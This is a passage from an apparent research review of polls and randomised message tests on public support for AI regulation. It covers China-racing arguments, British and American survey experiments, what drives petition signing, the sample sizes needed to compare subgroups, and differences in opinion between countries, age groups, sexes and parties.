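International cooperation also looks much less popular with Republicans when the alternative is acting independently. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans supported shared safety standards by 49% to 33%. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* describes a May 2026 poll that asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About 6 in 10 Republicans chose acting independently, while about the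 same share of Democrats chose coordinating. The two polls sampled voters differently, but acting independently is also a more attractive option than opposing safety standards.

This party gap could make arguments less useful. In experiments on oil drilling and immigration, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when parties are polarised, people rely more on what their party endorses and less on the substance of the arguments. They also become more confident in the opinions they form this way. The AI Policy Institute attributed its arguments to unnamed "supporters" and "opponents", so the same words could have quite different effects if party leaders took opposite sides on a treaty with China.

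The Program for Public Consultation tested the treaty idea more directly, though again without a control group, by asking about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without a human decision. One opposing argument was that countries or terrorists who refused to sign, or who cheated, would gain an advantage, and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back". It also included the claim that AI weapons could be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent found the whole argument convincing, but 74% still wanted America to work for the treaty.

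The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for the treaty was 81% in 2024. Support for testing AI programs before use barely changed over the same period, so the fall in treaty support may reflect more concern about military rivals, or just a difference between two opt-in samples.

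Polls suggest that people want America to stay ahead in the AI race but don't see this as a reason to leave companies alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate. The institute counts the first answer as support for oversight, but voters who wanted fewer rules so that America could beat China might also have chosen it, because only that option mentioned strategic advantage. The race is more clearly an argument for regulation in the case of export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries, which voters backed by 64% to 16%.

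In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, far fewer adults put great importance on competing with China than on keeping AI under human control, which suggests weaker support for racing. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to give up one to get the other, as advocates of racing say they must.

There is little randomised evidence on racing arguments. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly gave Americans different texts about an AI arms race with China. Respondents tended to agree mildly with both investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. In Stone's British experiment, adding "before China does" barely changed the share who thought it important for Britain to develop its own AI. Neither study shows whether fear of China would turn people against safety rules in 2026.

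### Five arguments for AI in Britain

One of the best-documented randomised tests of the opposing side's messages comes from Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications. Its *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes a survey of 2,004 British adults in February 2026. A control group read nothing, and five other groups each read one argument for AI, about 130 to 140 words long. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain.

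| Argument | Support | Difference from control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument (control) | 45.2% | | |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 55.6% | +10.4 | 0.008 |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52.0% | +6.8 | 0.083 |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 47.8% | +2.6 | 0.508 |
| AI can make us all better off | 45.5% | +0.3 | 0.931 |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45.3% | +0.1 | 0.976 |

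The public services argument probably changed minds. Its effect would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five messages, although its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 18 points.

Teneo's claim that only one argument changed minds is too strong. The public services and everyday life arguments differ by 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. With about 330 people per group, the test would probably have missed a 5-point effect. Teneo sells advice on choosing messages, so it benefits from finding that only one argument worked and that technology professionals failed to predict which. But it published the full texts, group sizes and p-values, including for the four arguments that didn't clearly work, so the result is easier to check than most sponsored research.

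The global success argument, that Britain "can't afford to sit it out" and that AI would help its firms take on global rivals, was a kind of racing argument. It had no clear effect, but it left out China and national security, and economic rivalry may frighten people less than military rivalry.

Companies that relied on people's ratings would have chosen the wrong argument. People found the safety reassurance about as believable as the public services argument (63% against 64%) and somewhat more relevant to them (60% against 56%), but support for AI among those who read it was almost identical to support in the control group. Reminding people of the risks may have cancelled out the reassurance. They may also have already assumed that Britain would have sensible rules, or believed the argument and still not wanted more AI.

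The winning argument is similar to the claim that regulation will hold back medical progress. Its promised benefits were faster diagnosis in the National Health Service (NHS), shorter waiting lists, and new treatments for cancer and dementia. Of 186 people who liked the argument and explained why, 27% mentioned waiting times, 24% mentioned less paperwork for frontline staff, and 13% mentioned medical research. Opponents of regulation might therefore persuade more people by promising earlier hospital appointments than by promising cures that are years away.

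Teneo measured support for using AI, not opposition to regulating it. Afterwards, when participants chose AI's most important drawback, 47% picked a safety or security problem and 15% picked the loss of middle-income jobs. Someone can want AI to shorten hospital waiting lists and also want the government to test the most powerful models before release. To use support for AI in hospitals as an argument against those tests, a company would have to persuade people that the tests would delay their treatment. Teneo didn't make that claim in its message, and campaigners for safety rules could reply that software for booking appointments wouldn't need the tests.

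## From concern to political action

Someone can worry about AI and want strict laws on it but do nothing to get them. Most message tests measure only worry or policy support, because researchers can measure either with one question. Campaigns need people to sign petitions, march, write to legislators or change their vote, and a message that raises concern may not lead to any of these.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Why it may go no further |
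|---|---|---|
| Concern | People rate how worried they are | They may be just as worried about twenty other things |
| Policy support | People say whether they favour a rule | They may not care much whether it passes |
| Salience | People rank issues or name the ones that come to mind | They may see nothing useful to do |
| Stated willingness | People say whether they would sign or march | They may not follow through |
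| Action | Researchers count signatures, donations, marchers or votes | Legislators may ignore it |

The numbers in this table tend to fall from top to bottom. Three-quarters of Americans want more regulation of AI, but few voters count it among their top issues, and most of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition never did.

### How much AI matters next to other issues

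When people rate issues one at a time, they can call every issue important, so almost all issues get high ratings. For the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), researchers asked 2,010 Australian adults how important ten issues were to them personally. AI ranked eighth, with 68% calling it very or moderately important. Digital privacy (87%), the future of employment (83%) and misinformation (80%) ranked highest. On "very important" answers alone, AI ranked sixth, with 35%.

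Most of the ten issues were about technology or data, so the list doesn't show how concern about AI compares with concern about rent or hospitals. It may also understate concern about AI, because someone who expects chatbots to take jobs and spread lies online could have expressed that under employment and misinformation.

Lists that include ordinary political issues put AI much lower, as when Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 in January 2026.

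*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) describes a Rethink Priorities survey that asked about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 how much they worried about AI's effects. Nineteen percent did not worry at all, 37% worried "only a little bit" and 29% "a fair amount", which leaves about 15% who worried more. Half of the sample was also asked about statements on AI, and on average they agreed that it poses significant danger, by 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, so many people evidently think AI is dangerous without worrying about it much.

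Neither question compares AI with other issues, so the survey doesn't strictly measure salience. But it shows that general worry about AI and worry about extinction can move in opposite directions. Jamie E and David_Moss estimate that 59% of adults would have reported more worry about AI in early 2025 than in April 2023 (50% would mean no overall change). Over the same two years, YouGov's figure for concern about human extinction fell from 46% to 37%.

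The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how often people name AI without being shown a list of risks. The survey asks respondents for three events that could cause human extinction, starting with the most likely. The group used the same question in its 2023 tests of news items. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, which followed a summer of news about rogue AI.

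The latest survey had only 300 respondents, all from the online panel Prolific. If the previous one was the same size, the true rise since December was probably between 3 and 17 points, so awareness has very likely grown. Longterm Wiki puts the share of people who bring up existential risk from AI unprompted at 12%. This matches the April 2023 reading, and if that reading is the source, the figure is badly out of date.

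"Aware" only loosely describes what the question measures. Someone who has read three books on AI risk but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely would count as unaware. But the question brings up extinction, so a person who names AI may never otherwise think about the subject. The Existential Risk Observatory post concedes that the 34% means little by itself and puts more weight on the trend.

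### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, released the most direct test so far of which AI harms make people want to act. It had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, with chance deciding who read what, and measured their willingness to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance. The trial covered eleven harms, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the scores of four of them on a 100-point index:

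| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms. The post doesn't explain how Social Change Lab built the index, but the researchers almost certainly set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the rest against it. If the index were a direct measure of willingness from 0 to 100, environmental harms could have scored 100 only if everyone who read about them gave the highest possible answer. The scores therefore only make sense as comparisons between harms, and a 14 doesn't necessarily mean near-total failure.

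The meaning of extinction's score of 14 depends on what zero represents. Suppose zero is the control group, and reading about environmental harms made 10% more people willing to act than in that group. Reading about extinction would then have made only 1.4% more people willing.

But if the index averages three measures of willingness, each scaled so that the weakest harm gets 0 and the strongest gets 100, a score of 14 could mean that extinction hardly moves anyone or that it works almost as well as environmental harms. Suppose the weakest harm adds 8 points of willingness on every measure and the strongest adds 10. Extinction could come last on two measures, score 42 on the third and average 14. It would still add at least 8 points on each measure, which is at least four-fifths of the effect of environmental harms.

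By the end of the study, over a quarter of participants, at least 867 people, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post concludes that the findings aren't "hypothetical hand-wringing". The signatures show that many participants were prepared to act, but they don't support the ranking, because the total combines people who read about different harms.

The post doesn't give signing rates for each harm or for a control group. The texts had no effect if a quarter of people would have signed without reading anything, but a large one if only a tenth would have. The harms might also rank differently by signatures than by willingness.

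A quarter is far more than the roughly 3% of all respondents who signed in the job-loss experiment. Part of the gap may come from how easy it was to sign. The British petition also asked for something popular, since the post reports that 89% of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real powers.

The middle of the ranking is less certain than the ends. If each participant read about one harm and there was a control group of the same size, each group had about 290 people. Groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in signing rates. Jobs and relationships are 20 points apart on the index, but the difference in what people were willing to do could be small enough to be due to chance.

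Extinction also came last when Trippenbach and colleagues used a MaxDiff test to ask Americans what would make people act, which makes the result more credible. The other study measured people's responses after they had read about a harm, while the MaxDiff test made them choose between messages, so the two are unlikely to share the same flaw. Extinction probably mobilises fewer people than closer harms do. The studies disagree about which harm mobilises people most, but jobs ranked first in a MaxDiff test that didn't include an environmental theme.

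### Worry and willingness rank harms differently

Other accounts of Social Change Lab's research seem to put a different issue first. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter on opposition to AI, reports that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern and is "therefore" the most likely to prompt protest.

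AI's use in warfare can worry people most even when its environmental harms make more of them willing to act. A British reader can do very little about an autonomous drone, but can object to a planned data centre before the planning committee's deadline and lobby a local councillor who wants to be re-elected.

Jobs and relationships show a similar mismatch. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries and found that their top concern was AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. But jobs scored well above relationships on Social Change Lab's index. This is only a hint, because the two studies covered different countries and probably described the harms differently.

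Reading about AI-enabled warfare also reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If so, a campaign to make people take extinction seriously might do better to describe a weapon that could cause it. This would fit the Engagious focus groups, whose participants took catastrophic risk seriously only after hearing about a real incident. Warfare is already a danger and could also lead to catastrophe, so readers don't have to accept a long argument about what goals an AI might have.

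### Anger, timing and other people

Social Change Lab found that willingness to act went with anger, a sense that the harm is happening now, and concern for other people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action; anxiety did not. This matters for extinction warnings, which are more likely to frighten people than to make them angry at anyone in particular.

Anger was not randomly assigned, just as fear was not in Roniger's experiment. People who already disliked technology companies may have been both angrier after reading and more willing to sign. To show that anger itself causes action, researchers would have to describe the same harm with and without blaming somebody, then compare how many people sign.

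Roniger found a link between fear and support for a pause, but that is support for a policy rather than political action, so the two studies may not conflict. Fear might make people want the government to step in while anger makes them act themselves, and neither study rules that out.

The evidence on timing has a similar weakness. Unlike extinction, environmental damage is already happening, but the two also differ in almost every other way. Menon and Zhang varied only the date in their job-loss forecasts. Nearer dates didn't clearly cause more worry, but the researchers didn't measure action, so a nearer date could still help prompt people to act.

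Concern for others may explain why messages about children do well. The forum post suggests that harm to relationships would score much higher than 38 if the text were about teenagers and AI companions. This is plausible, but Social Change Lab didn't test it.

The timing of the trial may also have affected the scores. More participants wrote about child safety in their open answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, making sexualised images of real people. Random assignment keeps such news from favouring one group of participants, but the news can still make one harm more persuasive that week. If the trial were repeated in a month with many news stories about rogue AI, extinction might score better.

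### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The best evidence that persuading people is different from getting them to act comes from experiments on other causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had most of them talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

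People who said they were willing to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and mixing all the strategies increased them by 23.7.

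The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. This difference matters for AI regulation because most people already favour it. A message might double the number of people who ask for an AI regulator while support for one stays at 89%, and an ordinary survey experiment would record it as a failure.

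Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, and they warn that studies of attitudes alone may mislead. But they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, and with so few strategies the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In the first experiment, which had 15 conditions, the correlation was 0.05, with a range of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

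The result also conflicts with the review *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, in which attitudes were a good guide to which message would change behaviour more. The difference may be that a chatbot keeps asking for a signature, while most messages in the review presumably presented their argument only once. A leaflet or television advertisement about AI is more like the messages in the review. The chatbot experiments are probably the better guide for a volunteer collecting signatures door to door.

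These experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that anger is essential. Strategies based on emotion, planning, identity and small commitments raised signing by similar amounts. Perhaps asking people for a specific, easy action matters more than which feeling a campaign arouses. But the participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and a campaign would have to hold people's attention without paying them.

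### Marches and planning disputes

Attendance and signature counts offer evidence from outside experiments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, helped to organise the march, and the post describes the gap as Social Change Lab's finding "written in behaviour".

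The comparison is limited because marching through London on a cold day takes far more effort than signing a petition, so 300 marchers may represent as much commitment as 1,800 signatures. The people in Pennsylvania were also trying to stop a particular building near their homes, while the marchers wanted companies and governments to slow down a whole industry.

The march was also about more than extinction. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Speakers and marchers talked about water use, artists' work, corporate power and jobs as well as human extinction. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI was copying their work. People came for different reasons, so the turnout can't show how well any one argument mobilises them.

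The second march drew more people than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which had attracted only a few dozen. But it also had another organiser, broader themes and more news behind it, and any of these could explain the larger turnout.

Data centre campaigns are clearly the bigger movement. According to the forum post, they include more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, and opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Most of these people are protesting about electricity bills, noise and water, as noted in the post. Their success is good evidence that people will act against a local harm when there is an identifiable decision-maker, but much weaker evidence that they would act on the safety of AI models.

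### Did AI change votes in the 2026 midterms?

Votes matter to campaigners because public opinion alone often changes little. The forum post cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what government did. The post argues that this changes when politicians could lose their seats over an issue, and gives Britain's online safety law as an example. It also raises gun control as a counterexample, where huge and lasting public pressure hasn't produced the federal laws campaigners wanted.

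There seems to be no good evidence yet that the issue of AI changed votes in the American midterms of November 2026. The Bryson Gillette study from the week before measured opposition to superintelligent AI, which is a policy view. That view can change a person's vote only if they see a difference between the candidates on AI and care enough about it to switch parties, or to vote instead of staying home.

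Even a small group of voters who switch candidates because of AI could affect an election. Suppose 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues and one in ten of them switches candidate because of it. That is 0.6% of all voters, too few to notice in an ordinary poll. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 1.2 points, enough to decide a close race, but if half switched each way, the gap would stay the same.

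Individual races provide little evidence of whether concern about AI affects votes. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate for local office, campaigned against a planned $165 billion data centre. We can't tell how much her result reflected views on AI rather than views on water, electricity prices or Bernie Sanders, who endorsed her. Tech Oversight's count of races with advertisements about technology companies doesn't help much either, because campaigns also pay for advertisements that don't work.

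Asking voters afterwards whether AI affected their choice would have the problem that Graham and Coppock identified. A Democrat who dislikes AI companies might say AI affected a vote they would have cast anyway. Blue Rose Research's message tests avoid this, but they measured support within a survey, before voters were exposed to the rest of the campaign again.

A better test would have used the election itself. A campaign could have randomly chosen which of several hundred neighbourhoods got its leaflets about AI, then compared the official results in neighbourhoods that got them and those that didn't. This would have measured actual votes, including any that the leaflets drove to the other side. The test would have needed many neighbourhoods, because one leaflet probably has a small effect and local results vary for many other reasons.

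## Differences between countries and social groups

A leaflet about AI can't persuade people who already agree with it, although it might get them to act. So if a campaign wants to persuade people, the neighbourhoods where polls show the most worry may not be the best places to send leaflets, even though reports often treat the most worried people as the best audience.

Among likely American voters in June 2026, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, according to the AI Policy Institute. If a leaflet raised these figures to 69% and 55%, women would still be more concerned than men, but the leaflet would have moved men by 8 points and women by 4. To compare persuasion, researchers have to estimate the treatment effect in each group and subtract one from the other. Very few studies of AI messages have done this with enough people.

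### Why comparing groups takes so many people

Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them read a message, and s is the standard deviation of their answers. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares two standard errors:

standard error of the average effect = 2s ÷ √N

standard error of the difference between the effects in two equal halves = 4s ÷ √N

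When a sample is split into two equal groups, the estimated effect in each group is about 1.4 times as uncertain as in the full sample, because each group has half as many people. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's multiplies the uncertainty by about 1.4 again, so the difference between the groups is about twice as uncertain as the effect in the full sample.

In an experiment with 1,000 people and a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly, the standard error is 3.2 points for a message's average effect and 6.3 points for the difference between its effects on men and women. The experiment would very probably detect an average increase in concern of 10 points. But if the message raised concern by 12.5 points among men and 7.5 among women, the 5-point difference would be smaller than its standard error.

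The table shows how many people an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. In every row, detecting the 10-point average effect takes about 780 people.

| Effect on men | Effect on women | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 | +7.5 | 5 | 12,500 |
| +15 | +5 | 10 | 3,100 |
| +20 | 0 | 20 | 780 |

The blog post treats the top row as the usual case, because a message that works at all tends to work on most people to some degree. The post's title refers to the ratio between 12,500 and 780, which is about 16. An experiment just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference.

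Groups of unequal size are even harder to compare. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is about 3.3 times that of the average effect.

Comparing groups by testing for significance separately in each one is as misleading as comparing two messages that way. Suppose a message raised concern by 7 points among women and 5 among men, with a standard error of 3 points in each group. Only the effect on women would be significant, so a report might conclude that the message persuades only women. But the two effects differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 4.2. The research methods blog Data Colada calls this inference "bad reasoning" and lists it among the reasons so many small studies seem to find group differences. It also describes an imaginary researcher who gets a disappointing result, splits the sample by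 the age of people's fathers, and finds a significant effect.

Small studies can also miss real differences. At the Harvard talk on extinction, Kestin and Soares found no significant differences between 25 people from academia and 64 others. A comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.66 standard deviations or more, so academics may well have reacted somewhat differently.

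### Americans and Dutch people in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory made an early attempt to compare countries, described in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, with participants from the United States and the Netherlands. Each survey used one video or article about the dangers of AI. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate across all 500 people rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

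The choice of material makes it hard to compare the two nationalities. Seven items were in English, including a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie with the claim that we are all going to die in its title. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles, one of which argued that the government's digital agenda should be more ambitious. If the Dutch participants read the Dutch articles, as seems likely, they saw milder material than many of the Americans did, and no videos. Videos raised estimates more than articles did, so a larger rise among Americans could have come from the material rather than a national difference.

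A fair comparison would give people in both countries the same text, in translation, and include a control group in each. Hoes and Gilardi had a better basis for such a comparison because one of their headline experiments included both Americans and Britons. The clearest sign that persuasion differs between countries is that the pessimistic job-loss speech raised demand for intervention more in Italy than in Germany.

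### Where people worry more

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey measured opinions and did not test any messages, though it is sometimes cited alongside message tests. It questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, across the five countries combined, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

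Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, reports from a follow-up survey that Swedes viewed AI's effects more negatively than people in the five countries had a year earlier, and that more of them expected AI to worsen unemployment. Opinion in the five countries may have shifted since then, which could explain part of the gap.

Americans are among the people most worried about AI worldwide. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed Americans and 28,333 adults in other countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*. Concern was about as high in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece as in the United States, while South Koreans and Indians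 were more optimistic.

India looks quite different in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), where 40% of its Gen Z respondents called the dangers of AI "very serious", the same share as in the United States and about three times the share in China (13%). Both results can be true, because someone can expect serious dangers and still be excited about AI. GlobeScan's figures also cover only young people, and Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, warns that online samples in India include too many educated, urban, white-collar people.

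In many poorer countries, some people have never heard of AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Kenya and Nigeria. About 12% said they had not heard of AI. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good for humanity and 43% thought it was bad. An experiment in these countries could sometimes test the loss-of-control argument on people who are new to the subject, which is now very difficult in the United States.

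Countries also differ in whom people trust to deal with the danger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore. A message that ends with a proposal for government inspections might therefore persuade more people in Singapore than in the United States, even if both audiences were equally worried.

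### Experiments outside rich Western countries

The published experiments on catastrophe messages come from the United States and a few other rich Western countries, such as Britain and Australia. Two registered experiments have tested job-loss messages elsewhere, but no results seem to have been published from either.

The larger experiment, reported in *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (Scartascini, 2025), randomly assigned 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico to four groups. One group saw a headline warning that up to 60% of current jobs could disappear, another read that the changes would be slow, a third read that AI would eliminate pointless jobs, and a control group saw no headline. Everyone then chose whether, if AI reduced the need for human labour, government should make firms keep their workers, tax people who still have jobs to support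 those who don't, or stay out of it.

With all four countries combined, this experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 6 points on an evenly split question. But only about 260 people per country read each headline, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between a headline's effects in Brazil and Mexico only if it was about 17 points or more.

In *Public Perceptions of AI's Influence on Employment*, Shen (2025) planned to recruit 800 people in the shopping districts of Guangzhou, China. Participants would scan a code with their phones, and some, chosen at random, would be told what share of Chinese workers had jobs exposed to AI. The questions covered unemployment benefits, a universal basic income and whether people wanted their children to become government officials. Shoppers in one wealthy city can't represent China, but random assignment would still show whether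 the information changed their views.

Other research from these regions measures opinion. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used surveys of more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear about losing jobs to AI and robots. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among possible existential threats. If the wider Chinese public agrees, extinction messages would have more room to raise concern there than in America, but might also seem less believable.

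The policy experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg included Brazil, China, India and South Africa, but it didn't test arguments. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072), which doesn't show that Chinese people are indifferent to safety. Brazilians slightly preferred letting technology firms regulate themselves, and the Chinese preferred national rules to international ones.

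These differences may partly reflect the quality of the answers. In the same survey, 52.6% of respondents in India and 41.5% in Brazil failed what was presumably an attention check. Careless answers could have made real preferences look weaker if these respondents stayed in the analysis, and removing them may have left an unusual sample.

### Women and older people

The table gives the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 results for likely American voters. The rest of each group were neutral or unsure:

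| Group | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 41% | 26% |
| Aged 35–49 | 50% | 17% |
| Aged 50–64 | 53% | 24% |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 12% |
| Women | 65% | 14% |
| Men | 47% | 24% |
| Democrats | 61% | 14% |
| Independents | 55% | 17% |
| Republicans | 52% | 23% |

Each age group contained roughly 200 to 400 people, so the 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3-point gap between the two middle groups could easily be.

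Several surveys have found that women are more worried about AI than men. Pew Research Center found that 47% of women and 32% of men in Britain were more concerned than excited. Seismic found the same pattern across the five countries it surveyed, and Futurion found it in Sweden. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, found that women consistently expected less benefit from AI for themselves and for society than men did.

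Other surveys give some support to the age difference. Older people were more supportive of regulating AI in the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 50% of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Young voters still supported some rules, with 74% wanting a guaranteed off switch.

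Pew found that in about half of the 25 countries it surveyed, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rose with education. A campaign that measured only concern might therefore pick an audience less interested in new rules. The two surveys covered different countries, however, so the same people may not show both patterns.

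### Party

American voters' views on AI safety rules differ little by party. These are the shares in favour in the AI Policy Institute's survey:

| Policy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Formal safety review | 64% | 66% |
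| Government-led standards | 67% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| National-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

The institute calls the party differences negligible. That description is probably right for the off switch, but the survey had only about 340 Republicans, so the true gap could be from zero to about 12 points. Only the gap on export controls is clearly larger than chance would usually produce. The three security policies at the bottom of the table all did better with Republicans, which makes a real difference more plausible, although the same people answered all three questions.

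A similar pattern appeared in the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But scores in a MaxDiff test average zero within every group, so Trump voters could have given weapons a higher score because they cared more about weapons or cared less about inequality. Neither study shows that a message about weapons would change more Republicans' minds.

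Americans are more divided in their worry about extinction from AI than in their views on AI policy. YouGov's polls show that this worry has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in general concern about AI fell just short of statistical significance.

American party differences don't necessarily apply elsewhere. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in which up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful. Among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain, positive and neutral answers were more common. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left–right ideology and support for regulating AI across the seven countries they studied.

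### Parents and young adults in the MaxDiff test

Several other claims about which groups prefer which messages come from this MaxDiff test alone. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and women favoured messages about children more than men did. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than other groups did.

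The result for older parents doesn't show that parenthood matters, because most people over 65 have adult children. Comparing older parents with childless people of the same age would be more informative. People without children ranked the messages about children second, so the theme also appeals to non-parents. Seismic's five-country survey found that 69% of parents worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues give no matching figure for other adults.

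Extinction messages ranked low in most groups, so that finding is fairly dependable. Their better result among people aged 18 to 24 is much less so, because that group had only about 120 people if the sample matched the American population. That result is too weak to justify taking extinction messages to universities, especially since the AI Policy Institute found that under-35s were the least concerned age group.

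### Which people change their minds

Seismic also used its five-country survey to look for promising audiences. It asked people to place themselves between opposing statements on 15 subjects, then used a computer to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar answers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups as especially easy to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot but fear for their jobs, and "World Guardians" are older, wealthier people who worry about society.

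Both groups vote and take part in civic campaigns more than most people, so it makes sense to look for volunteers among them. But Seismic chose them for their existing concerns and habits. It didn't test whether they react to a message differently from other people, and some may already be as worried as they will ever be.

Otto's summary reports that estimates rose 4.3 points more among women than among men, and 3 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among others. The gender difference is some of the only evidence that women are easier to persuade about extinction as well as more worried about AI. But the study had no control group, so women may have reacted more to answering the same question twice. The participants also came from Prolific, and the researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out in a comment that its American members are unusually liberal and educated.

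People's existing beliefs may predict how they respond to a message better than their age or sex does. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their concern, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Differences like this are easier to detect than most. If a message moves half the sample up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average effect is zero, but the difference between the halves is 20 points, which a sample of about 780 people is enough to detect.

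The job-loss speeches and the Harvard talk also suggest that existing views matter, though the ceiling effect explains some of this. A campaign can usually look up a neighbourhood's average age and past votes, but it has to ask people what they already believe about AI.

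## How far sponsored and academic tests can be trusted

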